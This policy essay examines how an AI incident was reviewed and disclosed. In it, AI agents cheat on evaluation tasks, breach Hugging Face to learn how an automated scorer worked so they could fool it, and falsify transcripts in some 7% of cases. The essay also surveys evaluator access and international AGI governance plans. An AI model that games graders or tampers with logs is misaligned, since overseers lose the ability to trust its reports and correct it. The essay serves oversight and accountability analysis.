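OpenAI also limited the reviewers to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property, although their private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred. It removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. In return, the reviewers could begin their report with a statement about what was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. Such a statement, which X's blacked-out risk report lacked, is a useful safeguard that is easy to provide, because it lets readers know whether the cuts matter without revealing what was cut.

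### Where the two accounts differ

The reports agree that an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Both reports also link the agents' behaviour to very hard or impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

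OpenAI and the outside reviewers differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got those answers. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

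What the agents were trying to do affects what OpenAI should do next. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to deceive the system that graded them, as the reviewers argue, hiding the answers would not have helped, and OpenAI has more reason to worry about whether its other checks work. The reviewers' explanation seems better supported, because agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them. OpenAI's report also acknowledges that agents tried to trick the grader, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis.

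The accounts of altered records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reviewers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were small and obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler cases. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from those the reviewers received. Otherwise, OpenAI missed tampering that the three reviewers found. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not ask about the difference.

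### What only OpenAI could report

The agreement of 29 July limited the review to seven questions about the models and their behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for any such investigation, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how much damage the attack did
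- how well OpenAI investigated it
- whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The public knows some of the most embarrassing facts on these subjects only from OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff shut the system down and made some repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the attack began to develop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

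OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But outsiders do not know who decided to let the test continue in June, what those people knew, or who approved the restart in July. Records of those decisions are governance records, and most could probably be published without helping an attacker. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike did this to assist OpenAI's lawyers, not to inform the public.

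OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes. That may be right, but its own report describes agents using message boards since May and finding improper ways around obstacles during training. One question the reviewers could not examine was whether these events form a pattern.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents or answer her question about them. The reviewers saw enough to report that OpenAI had clearly instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness in each target. Without the outside review, readers might have wondered whether OpenAI had told its agents to succeed by any means.

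### The Medicare files

A case in Australia shows how much depends on someone disclosing the incident. In June 2026 an AI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders and went public three days after the attack ended, so the incident was already public when OpenAI identified its agents. The Australian government had to wait for someone to tell it. Until then, nobody could request the records or call for an outside review, because those who might have did not know anything had happened.

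OpenAI was also slow to disclose its earlier problems. An internal team saw the message-board activity around 26 May, but OpenAI did not describe it publicly until 5 August, at a security conference. This delay was also about ten weeks. If the agents had never attacked another company, OpenAI might not have described the activity at all.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Many outside tests examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access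 as employees. Apollo would benefit from this arrangement, but its argument fits the facts.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in evaluators on these terms, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

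Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives more of the terms. The six METR staff have desks and company computers, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The METR staff cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models, because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work.

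OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR can set its own priorities, but in the first phase it can do so only within one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

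| | Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What the company can cut | Almost any non-public information | Only material in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What reviewers can say about the cuts | Whether important information is missing | Whether the cuts are excessive | How the cuts affect their conclusions |

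Both new arrangements give the evaluators better publication rights than the Hugging Face reviewers had. But Apollo has accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but also makes it harder to publish what a worried employee says about a decision that nobody wrote down.

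By December 2026 METR's team had been at Anthropic for about two months and Apollo's four months had just begun, so it was too early to tell how either company would react to a finding it disliked.

### Risk reports and government tests

METR had already read material that Anthropic withholds from the public. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models with some passages removed, and METR has reviewed several of them since October 2025. One review covered the February 2026 report's section on the danger that models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

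The review also seems to have influenced the report. METR (2026) published a review and then an updated version, which anticipated changes by Anthropic to the public text. METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

An outside reader who can check what a company removed from a report still cannot check what it never wrote down. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things in the 186-page report of August 2026 that it did not have to disclose, but he says his good opinion depends on assuming that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Employee-like access should help, because evaluators can compare the report with what they see inside the company.

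METR has also compared companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. METR published the report on 19 May, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It was a good warning, and it described a capability without helping attackers, but METR could not make anyone act on it.

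The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, also tests advanced models, some of them before release, and publishes some of its results. Britain's freedom of information law covers its records, with exceptions for security and commercial interests. The public has no similar right to METR's files. The United States blocked the institute from getting early access to new models until October 2026. The institute's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

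### Reviewers who need an invitation

The main objection to all these reviews is that the company chooses its reviewers and can decline to invite them again. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit this influenced some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and Wijk and colleagues made some changes in response.

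The terms had been worse in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could at least take it into account.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than for some other evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore do without the $400,000 of credits, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's logs.

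Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay the consulting company Accenture, another of its evaluators, for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it would still have a commercial reason not to offend the company.

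Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who believe the two former employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

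The best reply to the objection is that invited reviewers get access quickly. The Hugging Face reviewers started work nine days after OpenAI identified its agents and published four weeks later. The journalist who asked the European Commission for X's risk report still did not have it after two and a half years. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The reviewers also showed independence. They contradicted OpenAI on the motive, reported the altered transcripts, and obtained better data by complaining about what they had.

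But invited reviewers are faster only because nobody else has the right to enter. Air accident investigators often reach a crash site within days, and they don't need the airline's permission. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that an AI company, unlike a bank, can send its reviewers away or tell them not to examine its managers' decisions.

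It would make sense to keep inviting reviewers to write a quick first report and to give a public body the legal power to investigate what the reviewers could not. After the Hugging Face breach, such a body could have started by investigating the decision to let the test continue in June.

### A registry of incidents

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists said the registry should eventually become public and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

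The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI. But the public does not normally see the incident reports that the Act requires. A registry that eventually opened to the public would let outsiders count incidents, compare companies and check whether an "outlier" had happened before.

A registry would still miss incidents that a developer had not noticed, and OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. The registry would also need a reporting deadline and somebody who could punish a company for missing it. Otherwise a company could keep a case like Medicare off the list for as long as it liked.

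There should also be a time limit on "eventually". There is good reason to withhold the technical details of an attack until the affected companies have repaired their systems, but rarely to hide that the attack happened. The registry could publish the date, the developer and the type of victim within days, and add the details after the repairs. Hugging Face did much the same when it disclosed the breach on 16 July and published a technical account on 29 July.

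## Plans for a single international developer, from 1946 to 2026

In 1946 advisers to the US government proposed that one international body do the world's dangerous atomic work. Proposals since 2023 would create a similar body for AI, though one would not give it a monopoly. Secrecy was supposed to end eventually under the atomic plan, but the AI plans would keep some information secret indefinitely, and none includes a public right to request documents. They focus more on theft, and on one government seizing control, than on what outsiders could find out.

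### The atomic authority of 1946

The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the report. Only the Authority would mine uranium and thorium, run plants that could make material for bombs, and research atomic explosives. Countries and private laboratories would keep the safer work, such as most other research and small reactors. These reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb.

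The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was really for, whereas if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a warning. The Authority would also study explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a safe activity dangerous.

The United States held most of the secrets at the time, and it would give them up in stages:

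| Stage | What the United States would disclose | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First talks at the UN | Theory and general descriptions, mostly about peaceful uses | Negotiators could judge the plan and see that nothing important was missing |
| The Authority starts work in a field, such as mining | All its practical and theoretical knowledge of that field | The Authority could do its job |
| The Authority starts weapons research | Technical information about explosives | The Authority could stay ahead of anyone breaking the rules |

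Negotiators and the Authority's staff would receive the knowledge first, but the consultants wrote that once the plan was in full operation "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

Nobody can build a bomb from knowledge alone, which reduced the risk. The Authority would own the mines and plants and spread them across many countries. The consultants estimated in the State Department report that a government that seized the plants on its territory would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Other countries would see the seizure at once and have similar plants on their own territory.

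AI lacks this protection because a model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies them gets the finished product as well as the knowledge. Training a new model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but running a stolen model takes much less equipment. An AI developer could therefore publish a lot about its decisions and still always have hazardous details to protect.

The consultants wanted nations to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's work. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee the spending of government agencies. They left the details to whoever wrote the charter. They spoke of accountability to "nations and peoples", but under the arrangements they described, the Authority would answer to governments. If the Security Council had overseen the Authority, any of its five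 permanent members could probably have vetoed an order to release a document.

Publication let the public question the plan itself. After the State Department released the report on 28 March 1946, readers asked whether denaturing made fuel safe. Much of the plan's boundary between safe and dangerous work depended on the answer. According to a press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (State Department, 1946), General Leslie Groves had by then called together leading scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, to review the question. Publication had exposed a weak point in less than two weeks, but the public had to rely on scientists inside the secret project for the answer.

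The Soviet Union blocked a later version, the Baruch Plan, at the UN, so nobody found out whether the Authority would have been as open as the consultants hoped.

### CERN and the duty to publish

Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Because CERN does no military work, it avoids most of the conflict between openness and security.

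The duty covers research results but not votes, budgets or incident reports, so a laboratory could fully comply and still hide how it makes decisions.

CERN also loses control over what it publishes. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that CERN can prohibit military use of a technology through a contract, but not by publishing it. CERN therefore keeps ownership of its technology and licenses it to companies with conditions.

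An AI developer could copy the duty to publish for much of its research, but could not easily copy the ban on military work. A general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to armies, whatever its developer intended.

### MAGIC: a monopoly behind locked doors

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most secretive of the AI plans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Its member states would make such training illegal for everyone else and require cloud-computing companies to block it.

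MAGIC would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive systems would be cut off from the internet. Scientists would see only the parts of the project they needed for their work, and would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects elsewhere. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, even those from member states.

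Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for the vetting. Suppose MAGIC learned to get the same abilities from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. Someone else could apply that method to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness about safety measures does not help competitors the way openness about source code does. This example is an exception because a safety method can itself be a hazard detail.

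MAGIC would share its scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, with the public once it had verified that they posed no safety risk. The public might learn little else. The plan allows many countries to take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research. It anticipates that some states would join, and outlaw advanced AI at home, without access to MAGIC's internal work.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't name anyone who could overrule a refusal to release something. They say only that an international auditing body could complement MAGIC.

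Secrecy is a particular problem for MAGIC's best rule, which requires it to stop building more capable models if it cannot prove the current ones safe. MAGIC would be judging its own proofs. Mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians can check it for mistakes, so a proof that only MAGIC's staff could read would deserve much less trust.

Hausenloy and colleagues object to the "closed-door" development of AI by a few companies. MAGIC, the international developer they propose, would give some governments access to its work. It would be more closed to everyone else than the companies are now, because an employee who exposed wrongdoing at MAGIC might face prison.

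### CERN for AI: two levels of security

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more open design. The institution would be mainly European, with the UK, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, and would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The paper argues that the world needs several centres of AI development, so the institution would have competitors.

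An earlier report from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, set out how secrecy would work. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, divide the work into two tiers:

| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Most research, including efforts to understand how models work | Models above a set level of risk, sensitive defensive tools, and a unit that assesses AI threats |
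| Who has access | Outside researchers and partner companies | Selected staff, and governments that meet strict cybersecurity standards |
| Whom security should stop | Amateurs and most opportunistic hackers | Criminal groups, disloyal staff and most standard operations by leading state hackers |

The original CERN has no equivalent of the upper tier, so the name is a little misleading. That tier would contain the most dangerous models and the people who know most about their dangers. The threat unit would report risks to the relevant national authorities and pass specialised reports to bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency. Whether voters heard about a risk would depend largely on those authorities.

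The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues does more for the public than the other AI plans. They want secrecy to be the exception, and suggest that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme. They also want public progress reports, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure, during training, of what models can do. Disclosure at that stage would help with the problem in the iBorderCtrl case, where the judges ruled that the public could wait for the final results.

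They also argue that many public bodies disclose small details but hide the big decisions, so people can find out how a minor project spent its money but not why the leaders started the larger programme. They therefore propose a Mission Alignment Board of independent experts, which would audit strategic decisions and publish parts of its findings without interference from management.

The blueprint does not specify who would choose which parts of an audit to publish. The institution's leaders would also decide which tier each programme belonged in, so they could move an embarrassing programme into the upper tier and say that security required it. Someone outside the leadership should be able to challenge that choice.

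A board of representatives from member countries would sit above them all, working "without formal external oversight". It would appoint the first members of the Mission Alignment Board and approve their successors. Under the blueprint, nobody could overrule the representatives if they decided to keep information secret.

### The ARIA exemption

Petropoulos and colleagues base much of their plan's structure on Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom. When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation that needed to move fast.

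The blueprint's chapter on governance cites ARIA for the principle that transparency must be balanced against researchers' freedom, but does not mention the exemption. ARIA publishes information about its work but, like the UN, chooses what to release.

A European version would probably not inherit the exemption. The blueprint recommends setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships with industry. The right of access to documents under the EU treaties covers the EU's bodies, offices and agencies, so a journalist who was refused a file could probably complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the EU courts. The European Court of Auditors also reports on Joint Undertakings every year. This legal form would provide some of the outside oversight that the blueprint leaves out.

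That would help most with governance records. The institution could cite public security to withhold files in the upper tier, and judges would apply the limited review from *Sison*.

This protection also depends on the organisation's legal form. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected an organisation founded by treaty, like the original CERN, mainly because it would take too long to set up. If governments chose that form anyway, EU access law would probably not apply to it.

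### Intelsat for AGI: who would vote on secrecy?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) comes closest to an actual treaty. The research group published it as work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong. The proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

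The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 computing operations.

Forethought proposes very strong security. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Leaders from every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over, but they would not help outsiders read anything. The draft treaty at the end of the note includes neither measure.

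The draft treaty also has no clause on public access, no duty to publish reports and no appeal against a refusal. It is a short text in plain English, so this may simply be an oversight. But the voting rules suggest what would happen if nobody corrected it:

| Who holds equity | Share | Can they vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not clear for non-members |
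| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can, companies cannot |

Listed major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need a two-thirds majority. Publishing a test report or meeting minutes is not on the list, so a simple majority would decide, and the United States would have one on its own. It could keep a document secret even if every other member wanted to release it. Adding a right of access later would also need American consent, because it would mean amending the treaty, which is a major decision.

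Even the two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks. The proposal says that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty leaves this out. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could deploy a model without anyone else's agreement. Forethought clearly does not intend this, because it describes the American share as 52% of the votes. Outside readers can find this drafting error because Forethought published the draft.

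If the organisation hired a company that kept records of safety tests and internal objections on its own computers, a right to the organisation's documents might not cover them. The contract would have to require the company to hand those records over.

Countries that stayed out of the project but obeyed its rules could at least buy access to the models it chose to release. Their researchers could test those models, but not the ones that the project used only internally.

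### The argument against training AGI in secret

These plans assume that secrecy makes a project safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disputes this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He has American companies and their government in mind, but most of his argument would apply to an international developer as well:

1. A developer builds AGI and hides it for months, because its leaders fear a public backlash, their rivals or being shut down.
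2. Security rules mean that only a few dozen people can check whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group decides which of their warnings to take seriously.
3. Some faults lead a system to hide its own problems. A small group in a hurry is likely to miss at least one of these, especially if its members want to believe that they have been careful.
4. Even if the system turns out to be trustworthy, the same few people control it. They may be tempted to use it to gain power, or to avoid a trial for the risks they took.

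Kokotajlo compares this with some physicists' worry before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it would not. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but with fewer calculations and more guesswork.

He also explains why bringing in an overseer may not help. A president who learns about a dangerous project from a whistleblower might shut it down. The project's leaders therefore have a reason to tell the president first and ask for help with security. A president who has kept the secret with them for months is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

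Kokotajlo would still keep the weights secret. He wants developers to publish their best internal models' scores on capability tests, along with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticise it without asking permission. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a developer uses internally.

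There are three serious objections to this.

Publishing progress could make rivals work faster. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now thinks rivals are already going about as fast as they can and that China's government would find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues use the same project to show that a huge organisation can keep a secret. Kokotajlo's reading seems more relevant, because the project kept its secret from people who might have objected but not from its main rival.

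Even under a monopoly, news of a breakthrough could tempt a government to leave the treaty and start its own project. Secrecy could have the same effect, because a government that does not know what the developer has may assume the worst. The consultants of 1946 called secrecy between nations "a constant source of fear". It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Every outside account gives thieves another way to reach a model, and published scores show them which model is worth stealing. AI Futures Project answers that the main foreign adversaries will already know this. That is plausible for the largest intelligence services, but less so for criminals and smaller states.

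Misuse is the strongest objection, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous even if its users never obtain its weights. Monitoring would catch some abuse, but ten thousand users would be hard to vet. In the bird flu dispute, nobody was willing to take on the job of approving a much smaller group.

The objections are mainly about access to the models. They weaken the rest of the proposal much less, since a safety case is largely a governance record and a developer can remove hazard details before publishing it. A developer could give a few hundred vetted researchers access to its most dangerous models and still publish its argument for continuing to build them.

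An unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach, which supports Kokotajlo's concern about internal models. A larger group than the three outside reviewers would probably have found more.

### What changes when there is only one developer

An outsider who doubts an AI company's claims can currently compare the company with others. If OpenAI announced a training method that stopped its agents from cheating on tests, Anthropic could try the method on its own models and report that it did not work. Under MAGIC, anyone outside the consortium who tried to repeat that experiment at full scale would break the law.

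Outsiders could still test the method on smaller models, below the legal limit. But larger models sometimes behave differently, so the developer could always reply that a failure on a small model proved nothing about its own. Outsiders could not check whether the reply was true.

Expertise would also become scarce. Many current critics of AI companies have worked for one. If former MAGIC staff could not take similar jobs or discuss what they had seen, after several years few people outside would have recent experience with the most capable models. Journalists and judges would have trouble finding experts independent of the developer. Evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic would face the same shortage, because there would be no other developer to recruit or learn from.

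Member governments could fill some of this gap, but they would share the blame for any accident. They would therefore have a reason not to welcome whistleblowers, as does the president Kokotajlo describes, who has known the secret for too long.

Forethought's plan pays members profits in proportion to their investment and reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing, including those that never joined. Giving non-members a share is fairer than leaving them out, and it gives them less reason to steal the technology. But it also means that almost every government in the world would earn more if the project looked successful.

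Under the draft treaty, the members would also vote on which countries were in good standing. The listed conditions concern only forbidden training and aggression, so criticism would not be a valid reason to exclude a country. A poor country that depended on the income might still hesitate to complain.

Governments would not always all stay silent. The eight smaller founders would together have 15% of the equity, compared with America's 52%, and a government that had lost an important vote would have a motive to leak the documents. Countries shut out of the project would have even more reason to accuse it of recklessness, but the developer could easily dismiss them because they would have no comparable model to test and an obvious interest in the result.

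A monopoly would make some things easier for outsiders, because they would have one set of records to request and the developer would have no lawful competitor to keep them from. Forethought's main argument for a monopoly is that the developer could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it. A treaty could use some of that time for public scrutiny, for example by requiring the developer to publish its safety case at least sixty days before deploying a model.

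A second opinion might also be possible within a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They propose this to encourage different approaches, but it would also allow one laboratory to repeat another's tests. Forethought's draft would let the organisation approve large training runs by others, so an outside laboratory could also repeat its tests, although the organisation would then be choosing who checks its work.

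A better arrangement would reserve part of the computing power for a second team, appointed by a different body and free to publish its conclusions. This team could not reveal hazard details either, but it could say that it had repeated a test and got a different answer. The main drawbacks would be the extra computing power needed and a second group of people with access to the weights, whom thieves could target.
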